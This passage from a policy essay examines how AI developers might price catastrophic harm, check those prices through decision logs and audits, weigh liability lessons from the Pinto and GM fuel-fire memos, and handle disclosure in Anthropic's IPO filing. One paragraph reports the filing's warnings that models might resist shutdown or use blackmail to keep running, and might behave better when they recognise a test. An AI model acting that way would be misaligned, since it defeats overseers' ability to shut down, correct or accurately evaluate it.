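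Britain puts the burden of proof on the company, and that rule may be worth copying even where Britain's factor is not. New York had to show that ExxonMobil had misused its prices, so gaps in the evidence helped the company. If a developer had to show why it had rejected a precaution, missing records would count against it.

### The price a decision implies

An outsider who does not trust the stated price can calculate one from the company's behaviour:

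implied loss per incident = what the company gave up ÷ reduction in the probability of an incident

If a company accepts a precaution, its price must be at least this high. If it rejects one, its price must be at most this high. Suppose a developer made three decisions in a year about the same kind of incident:

| Decision | Cost | Cut in probability | Implied average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| March: delayed a release by 30 days | $120 million | 0.1 points | At least $120 billion |
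| June: rejected a new access check | $50 million | 0.2 points | At most $25 billion |
| September: bought better monitoring | $40 million | 0.05 points | At least $80 billion |

No single price fits all three decisions. Any price high enough to justify the March delay would also have justified the access check in June, nearly five times over. Perhaps a competitor was about to launch in June, or the check would have annoyed a large customer. The test shows the board which decision to ask about, but not the reason for it.

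The inconsistency may have an innocent explanation, since it disappears if the access check would have cut the risk by only 0.04 points, which raises the upper limit to $125 billion. But the company could also get this result dishonestly by changing the June estimate afterwards. The test therefore works only with estimates that staff recorded at the time, including those for precautions the company turned down. If the company kept records only of the safeguards it bought, it would have only lower limits, and a high enough price would always satisfy them all.

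A company can pass the test while using the wrong price. In the earlier example, a company that counted only the losses it could afford to pay valued the average incident at $27 billion instead of $208 billion. Its decisions would still be consistent if it used $27 billion every time. The test also works badly for comparing decisions about different dangers, because a company may reasonably value preventing a pandemic more than preventing a fraud.

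Outsiders can't yet apply the test to the Mythos and Astra decisions because they don't know how much the decisions cost or how much they reduced the risk. They would need both figures. If restricting Mythos Preview had cost Anthropic $2 billion, the implied loss would be at least $200 billion for a one-percentage-point cut in risk, and at least $20 trillion for a 0.01-point cut. The companies also had other reasons for caution, such as avoiding lawsuits and protecting their reputations, so the full cost would overstate the value they put on preventing harm to other people.

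### Sealed prices and decision logs

ExxonMobil said it kept the economic basis of its investment decisions private because competitors could use it. An AI company could make the same objection to publishing a price on harm. It can keep the price private and still prove when the price was set, either by depositing a sealed file with an outside body or by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, a short code that anyone can later compare with the original but cannot turn back into it. The file would need to contain the price, the incidents it covers, the cap on losses, the disproportion factor if there is one, and a rule for updating the figures. Without an updating rule, the price could become outdated, as the NRC's did.

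A company could cheat by depositing several sealed files, each with a different price, and later opening whichever one suited the decision. To prevent this, the outside body would have to count the deposits and allow only one to be in force at a time.

The probability is harder to set in advance, because staff can't estimate a model's risk before they have tested it. But they can record an estimate before they see the sales forecast, and keep each later version with the reason for the change. Over many releases, honest revisions should average about zero. If the estimate nearly always falls in the last weeks before a launch, and new safeguards don't explain the fall, a reviewer has good reason to be suspicious. Ten such launches would be only weak evidence, since the rare bad news that would raise the estimate might not have arrived yet.

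The log also has to record the options considered, the benefit of each, the price applied, and the name of anyone who overruled the result. Reviewers should concentrate on close calls. If a delay would cost $300 million and prevent $5 billion of expected harm, almost any price leads to the same choice, so reviewers can learn little from it about which price the company used. This was part of New York's difficulty, because the projects in its sample looked profitable at either cost.

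Few developers have many existing checks to build on. In Stelling and colleagues' study, seven of the twelve developers scored zero for involving internal auditors. Some had weakened their commitments in later versions of their frameworks, and without a log of the changes and the reasons for them, outsiders could not easily tell whether a revision was sensible or a retreat from the commitment.

### Embedded evaluators and audit laws

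An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside the company with access similar to that of its staff. The NRC similarly stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, and moves them on after some years so that they don't grow too close to the operator. An evaluator who is present when the safety team revises its estimate from 0.3 points to 0.14 can ask about the change that day, while an auditor who arrives months later will probably have to rely on a polished memo.

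Access to models and test results would not be enough to check the decision in the 90-day example, though. Evaluators would also need the $300 million forecast, which the finance department produces and safety evaluators have no obvious claim to see. A company may be more reluctant to share its sales forecasts than its test results. Evaluators who depend on the company for access may also soften their reports to keep it, so it matters who appoints them and whether they can publish a disagreement.

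Illinois's SB 315 requires audits of AI developers, and California's AB 1405 was written to create a state register of AI auditors. The most straightforward audit compares a developer's conduct with its own published framework. But if the framework puts no price on harm, the developer could pass such an audit whatever value it put on a disaster, including zero. To check an internal value, auditors would need the following access.

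| What the auditor is checking | What the auditor has to see | When |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate is sound | Scenarios, test results, each expert's original figures | Before release, and again once there are incidents to compare |
| The price came first | The sealed price and every later change | Deposited before anyone forecasts the benefit of the release |
| The decision followed | Benefit forecast, rejected options, any override | While the company can still change its mind |

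The estimate will remain the hardest to audit, but shared methods would help. Anterola and colleagues point out that developers often rely on private tests, which outsiders can't repeat. Existing thresholds also differ in what they compare a model with. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks measures added harm against a world without generative AI, while OpenAI's specifies no comparison, so the same model could cross one and not the other. Until companies agree on the comparison, two competent auditors could report different amounts of added risk for the same model.

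Timing limits all of these checks. A yearly audit could discover in December that a company had ignored its own price when it released a model in March. The company can still withdraw the model or add the missing safeguard if it sells access, but if it has published the weights, the finding comes too late to change that release.

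## Disclosing the value, and the legal risk of having written it down

The dated prices and decision logs an auditor needs would also help a lawyer suing the company. If a model helped somebody kill a thousand people, the victims' families could ask a court for the file in which the company multiplied possible deaths by $14.2 million and decided to launch. Company lawyers have worried about such documents since 1973, when staff at two American car makers put a price on deaths by fire.

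### The Pinto memo

At Ford, E. S. Grush and C. S. Saunby compared the cost of a change to vehicles' fuel systems with the harm it would prevent:

benefit = 180 deaths × $200,000 + 180 serious burns × $67,000 + 2,100 burned vehicles × $700 = $49.5 million

cost = 12.5 million vehicles × $11 = $137.5 million

*Mother Jones* made the memo famous in 1977. Many people have since believed that Ford used it to decide against protecting the fuel tank of the Pinto, a small car that could catch fire when hit from behind. The law professor Gary Schwartz corrected this account in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). Ford had prepared the memo for the federal car-safety regulator, to argue against a proposed rule on fuel leaks in cars that roll over. The memo covered a year's sales of cars and light trucks by every manufacturer in the United States, and it did not deal with rear-end collisions.

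The $200,000 was the regulator's own estimate of what a road death cost society, mostly in lost output. People often mistake it for Ford's forecast of its legal bills. The figure was far too low by modern standards, because today's official value of $14.2 million is roughly $1.8 million in 1972 prices. The change would have broken even at about $690,000 per death, and at $1.8 million its benefits would have been about two and a half times its cost.

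The best-known Pinto lawsuit, *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.*, followed a 1972 crash in California that killed the driver and badly burned a 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw. In 1978 a jury awarded him about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million, and an appeal court upheld that amount in 1981.

According to Schwartz, the jury never saw the famous memo because the judge kept it out of evidence. Jurors did see Ford's crash tests and evidence that safer designs would have cost only a few dollars per car. The appeals court condemned Ford for weighing lives against profits. The case is therefore some evidence that juries punish this kind of comparison, but it doesn't show how the memo itself would have affected the verdict.

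### The Ivey memo

The General Motors (GM) engineer Edward Ivey estimated that 500 people a year died in fuel-fed fires in the company's cars:

500 deaths × $200,000 ÷ 41 million cars on the road = about $2.40 per car

Jurors in Los Angeles saw this memo in 1999, in a case brought by six people burned in a Chevrolet Malibu. They also heard evidence that a safer design would have cost $8.59 per car. They awarded $107.6 million in compensation and $4.8 billion in punitive damages. The judge reduced the punitive award to about $1.1 billion, and the parties later settled. GM maintained that Ivey's figure had not influenced its design decisions.

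Ivey divided the cost of one year's deaths by the number of cars on the road, so his $2.40 is a cost per car per year. Comparing it directly with the $8.59 cost of the safer design makes the design seem not worth buying. Over a car's ten-year life, the $2.40 a year comes to about $24, before discounting. Even at $200,000 per death, the safer design would have been worth buying if it prevented more than about 36% of these deaths. A reviewer free to discuss the memo might have noticed the mistake.

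The two juries set punitive damages at about 50 and 45 times the compensation. Ratios that high would be harder to defend now, because the US Supreme Court indicated in 2003 that few ratios of ten or more would be constitutional. An AI accident could still lead to an enormous award, because the compensation alone might be billions of dollars.

### Viscusi's mock jurors

The economist Kip Viscusi tested how jurors respond to such analyses in *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000). Nearly 500 adults eligible for jury service read short descriptions of a car maker that had left a defect in its cars that caused people to burn to death. Each participant decided whether to award punitive damages and how much. In some versions the company had done no cost-benefit analysis. In others it had, using different values for a life, including one close to what courts typically awarded for a death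 and the much higher figure that the federal car-safety regulator used.

Participants tended to punish the company more if it had done the analysis, and using the regulator's higher value tended to raise the award. Viscusi attributed this to anchoring, the tendency to start from whatever number is in front of you. A juror who reads that the company valued a life at $3 million may treat that as the least it should pay, and add something as punishment. For an AI company that had considered a disaster with a million deaths, the anchor in its files might be $14.2 trillion.

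The effect also has a legal cause. Punitive damages usually require proof that the company consciously disregarded a danger, and a written analysis proves that it knew of one. A company with no analysis can argue that it didn't know. AI developers have mostly lost that defence already, because they publish warnings about the same disasters. Their additional exposure comes from the number in the analysis and what they decided after seeing it.

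The participants worked alone from brief summaries, without deliberation or a defence lawyer to explain the analysis. Viscusi also put similar questions to almost 100 state judges, who were less prone to these errors. In the car scenarios, the company had always left the defect in place, so the experiment can't show how jurors would treat a company that set a high price on harm and then delayed a product because of it.

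A company that accepts Viscusi's results has a financial reason to write nothing down. If the file would add $10 billion to the award after an accident, and the accident has a 1% chance of happening, keeping the file costs the company $100 million on average. In the fattest-tailed case of the earlier 90-day example, the file might lead the board to wait, for a net benefit to society of $324 million. But waiting would also cost the company $200 million in profit, so the company would bear both costs and receive almost none of the benefit.

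### A safe harbour for a written price

Viscusi returned to the problem in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (2015), after GM recalled millions of cars with faulty ignition switches. GM's compensation fund attributed 124 deaths to the fault. In a 2008 training presentation, GM had told employees to avoid words such as "defect" in their reports. Viscusi partly blamed courts' treatment of earlier risk analyses for the company's failure to think systematically about safety.

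He proposed that companies use the value of a statistical life, then $9.1 million, in product-safety decisions. Under his proposal, the law would not expose a company to punitive damages merely because it had analysed a risk properly and recorded the result, but victims would still receive compensation.

Such a safe harbour would remove part of the reason for silence, but it would be only as good as the official value. In 1973 the government's value was $200,000, so a safe harbour based on it would have covered Ford's memo. A rule that checked only the value would also protect a developer that put the risk of disaster at 0.02% when its staff believed it was 0.2%. A sensible version for AI would apply only if the company had set its value in advance, kept its staff's original estimates, and acted on the result.

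Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling, in *Priceless* (2004), object more fundamentally to putting a price on life. On their view, jurors' anger at a company for trading deaths against dollars may not be a mistake that the law should correct. A safe harbour would overrule that judgement. But a jury could still find that the company should have taken more care, and without a safe harbour the company may make the same trade and not record it.

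Viscusi's proposal also seems to conflict with Weil's plan to charge companies punitive damages for disasters that nearly happened. The two are compatible if Viscusi's proposal protects only companies that counted the full loss, including the part they could never pay. A company that counted only its own exposure would remain liable for the rest.

American hospitals already have a narrower protection. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can send its analysis of an error to a specialist safety organisation, and a patient who sues generally can't obtain that analysis but can still obtain the medical records. A similar rule for AI could protect the calculation of expected harm while keeping test results and incident logs available to the court.

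### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its registration statement for an initial public offering (IPO). Nearly a third of the filing's 335 pages describe risks to the business, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse or weaponise it or let it act with great autonomy.

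Some of Anthropic's warnings are more specific. It says that models might resist being shut down or use blackmail to keep running. Flaws in a model could pass to the later models it helps build, where they would be hard to find. Models could also improve too quickly for the company to evaluate them. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the company says that it makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and can't guarantee they will be right. It also warns that somebody could accidentally disable its safeguards, as had already happened with the filters on its contractors' chats.

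Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, which covers a September draft, quotes Anthropic as saying that models' possible awareness of being tested is "a significant limitation" on its ability to assess their safety. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the company's internal estimate of risk will be too low by an unknown amount.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have given a probability or a dollar loss for any of these disasters. It is much more exact about its commercial position:

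- It agreed to pay SpaceX's AI business up to $120.5 billion for computing, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.
- Its five biggest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, as Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* reports.
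- It in effect put its market opportunity at $40 trillion, based on the value of the work that "knowledge workers" did worldwide in 2025, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*.

Anthropic was willing to let investors see the $40 trillion figure, even though it is a rough estimate of something nobody can measure well. So uncertainty alone doesn't explain why there is no estimate of expected harm. The September draft also gave no figure for spending on safety, though Anthropic said separately that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July.

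Most of the warnings concern harm to shareholders. Anthropic says, for example, that developing models faster than it can make them safe could lead to regulation or damage its reputation. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, lists the end of humanity alongside the company's dealings with the Pentagon and Dario Amodei's reputation. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic tells the public little about the risks to anyone but investors, and calls for a second prospectus to cover them. thezvi thinks Anthropic wanted to sound as much like a normal company as possible and played down the danger considerably.

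Byron Deeter of Bessemer Venture Partners, which owns Anthropic shares, praised the draft's "unique set of disclosures", according to *Safer AI through more powerful models* in The Business Times. He has an interest in Anthropic's success, but he is probably right that few companies have warned investors so openly about their own product.

SpaceX, which owns xAI and listed in June, gave 38 pages of its 277-page filing to risks, or about 14%, compared with 28% for Anthropic. The difference is weak evidence about safety, because SpaceX also launches rockets and sells internet access, and a company can lengthen its warnings without learning anything new about the danger. OpenAI cannot be compared yet. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reports that OpenAI filed confidentially in June, but that Sam Altman then signalled the listing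 would not go ahead. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) notes that by November OpenAI was reportedly considering 2027.

### Why a warning is safer than an estimate

American securities rules require a company to describe the material factors that make its shares risky, but not to say how likely each one is or how much harm it would do. Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on its probability and its size relative to the company.

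The judgment-proof problem therefore affects disclosure too. In the release example, the disaster's expected harm to everyone is $5 billion, but shareholders' own expected loss is $1.4 billion, or 0.1% of what they own. A lawyer could reasonably doubt that the estimate is material. The State of AI, a website that discussed the listing before the filing became public, similarly observed that risk factors exist to warn investors that they might lose money.

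Liability gives companies another reason not to disclose a number. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in an offering can sue if the registration statement contained a false statement of material fact or left out something needed to keep it from misleading them. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Anthropic and its existing shareholders sold 980 million shares at $83. If a misstatement caused the price to fall to $60, buyers could claim up to about $22.5 billion. A company can easily reduce that risk by adding another paragraph of warnings, but disclosing a figure adds to the risk because the figure could be wrong.

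Congress gave companies some protection for forecasts in 1995 but excluded initial public offerings. An estimate of catastrophic risk might still count as an opinion, and in the *Omnicare* case (2015) the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not false just because it turns out to be wrong. Such an opinion can still mislead investors if the company leaves out facts that undercut it. Suppose a developer publishes a risk of 0.1% when half of its safety staff have written down 0.4%. After a disaster, shareholders would argue that the developer should have disclosed the disagreement. The State of AI pointed out that an Anthropic researcher had already described the danger publicly under his own name, so his account would have been evidence against a filing that played it down.

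Broad warnings don't protect a company completely. A federal appeals court ruled in 2021, in a case against Alphabet, Google's owner, that a company can mislead investors by describing a problem as a mere possibility when it has already happened. That gives developers a reason to disclose past incidents. Anthropic cited its recent cybersecurity incidents and a 2025 case in which it said Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its coding tool against about 30 targets. But the law gives developers little reason to publish an estimate of accidents that might happen.

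### After trading began

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, 34% above the offer price of $83. The sale raised $81.3 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic soars 34% to US$2 trillion valuation on Wall Street debut*. A 0.1% chance of a disaster that made the shares worthless would lower the value of an $83 share by about 8 cents, which nobody could detect in a rise of $28.50. The rise is therefore not evidence that investors had examined the warnings and judged the danger small.

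At the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Shares Surge on Nasdaq Debut Reaching 1.44 Trillion Cap*. The promise has some legal weight because California's SB 53 bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. But the promise doesn't specify a level of confidence, so it would be difficult to prove that the company had released a model too soon.

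Anthropic must now also file quarterly and annual reports and disclose any material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material. An incident that mainly harms outsiders could be judged immaterial, for the same reason as the $5 trillion disaster.

### What developers must report to governments

SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice concern harm to the public, so they come closer than securities law to covering the information needed to value catastrophic risk internally.

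| Rule | What the developer reports | Who receives it | Must it give numbers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, for a new model | Summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | The public | No |
| SB 53, for internal use | Summary of its risk assessments, normally every three months | California's Office of Emergency Services | No |
| RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Safety framework, and safety incidents within 72 hours | The public for the framework, a state office for incidents | No |
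| EU Code of Practice | Model report, with estimates of probability and severity and the reasons for accepting the risk | The EU's AI Office, with a public summary where necessary | No, but it may |

SB 53's summary requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A developer can remove trade secrets, or details that would endanger public safety, from what it publishes. It must explain what kind of information it removed, if it can do so safely, and keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could later compare the published and full versions. But the law doesn't prescribe a method for assessing risk, so a developer can comply by summarising an assessment that concluded the risk was "low".

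The Code of Practice comes closest to requiring an internal value. Signatories must estimate how likely and how severe each systemic risk is, and one example of an acceptable format combines a probability range with a range of damage in euros. A probability of 0.01–0.1% and damage of €10–100 billion would imply expected harm of €1–100 million. But signatories can instead use a rating such as "moderate", and a company worried about lawsuits will probably do that rather than give numbers.

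A developer that gave EU regulators a range in euros and California regulators only a qualitative description would have described the same risk in two ways. ExxonMobil's two sets of carbon costs were lawful because they measured different things, and an AI company would need an equally good explanation for its differing descriptions. It could avoid the problem by basing every report on a single written estimate.

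Regulators have gone further with carbon. IFRS S2, the international climate reporting standard, requires a company to say whether it uses an internal carbon price and, if so, what the price is and how the company applies it. In March 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a narrower requirement for companies whose internal price was material to how they managed climate risk. The SEC suspended the rule within weeks because of court challenges and stopped defending it in 2025. A similar rule for AI would require only companies that already had a price for catastrophic risk to disclose it, so a company could avoid disclosure by not setting one.

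### Publishing the figure or filing it in confidence

If developers published the values they put on catastrophic risk, outsiders could compare them. Suppose two companies release similar models, and one reports expected harm of $1 billion a year and the other $50 million. Researchers, insurers and customers could ask which assumption caused the twentyfold difference. Publishing would also make it harder for a company to quietly lower its estimate shortly before a launch.

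Disclosure of toxic chemical releases has a somewhat encouraging record. American factories have had to publish their releases of listed chemicals since the late 1980s, and reported releases of the original core group fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999. Some of that fall came from changes in how factories counted releases rather than from cleaner production. An AI developer could likewise halve its estimate of catastrophic risk without reducing the risk.

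Publication would also give companies a reason to report low estimates. If two developers each impose $2 billion of expected harm a year, and one reports that figure while the other reports $200 million, the honest company will look ten times as dangerous. It may lose customers and staff, and other developers would learn to report lower figures.

Some details shouldn't be public in any case. The steps behind an estimate are much more sensitive than the total. For a biological attack, they might include which stage most attackers fail at and how much a model helps with it. Regulators could use that information to decide where to require safeguards, but publishing it would also help attackers decide where to concentrate.

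Confidential filing keeps those details from being published and reduces the commercial penalty for a high figure. Companies still have an incentive to report a low figure, because a regulator that sees a high one may demand more safeguards. Confidential filing also gives companies less protection in lawsuits than they may expect. California exempts the reports it receives under SB 53 from public-records requests, but victims who sue can still ask the company for its own copy. Only a rule that protects the analysis in court, like the one for hospitals, would address the concern that began with Ford and GM.

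An AI regulator could publish comparable figures without the sensitive parts by adapting a method from bank regulation. The Federal Reserve tests large banks against the same hypothetical recession and publishes the losses it projects for each. The AI regulator could likewise define a few attacks, fix the loss from each one, and ask every developer how much its models raise its probability. If the loss were $1 trillion and two companies reported added chances of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, the published figures would be $100 million and $10 million. Because the loss is fixed, the tenfold gap could only come from the probabilities, and the regulator could inspect the evidence for both in private. The method would leave out any disaster that the regulator hadn't imagined, so each company would still need its own broader estimate.

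Disclosure could follow the timing used for share offerings. Anthropic submitted its draft registration statement to the SEC confidentially on 1 June, which gave officials almost five months to question it before the public version appeared. The SEC usually publishes its correspondence with a company some weeks after a review ends. An AI regulator could similarly review the full estimate before a release, then publish a summary and its own questions so that outsiders could see what it had challenged. But Reuters obtained Anthropic's draft in September, about a month before the company made its filing public. If developers expect that customers and rivals may eventually read an internal value filed in confidence, they will again feel some of the pressure to keep the figure low.
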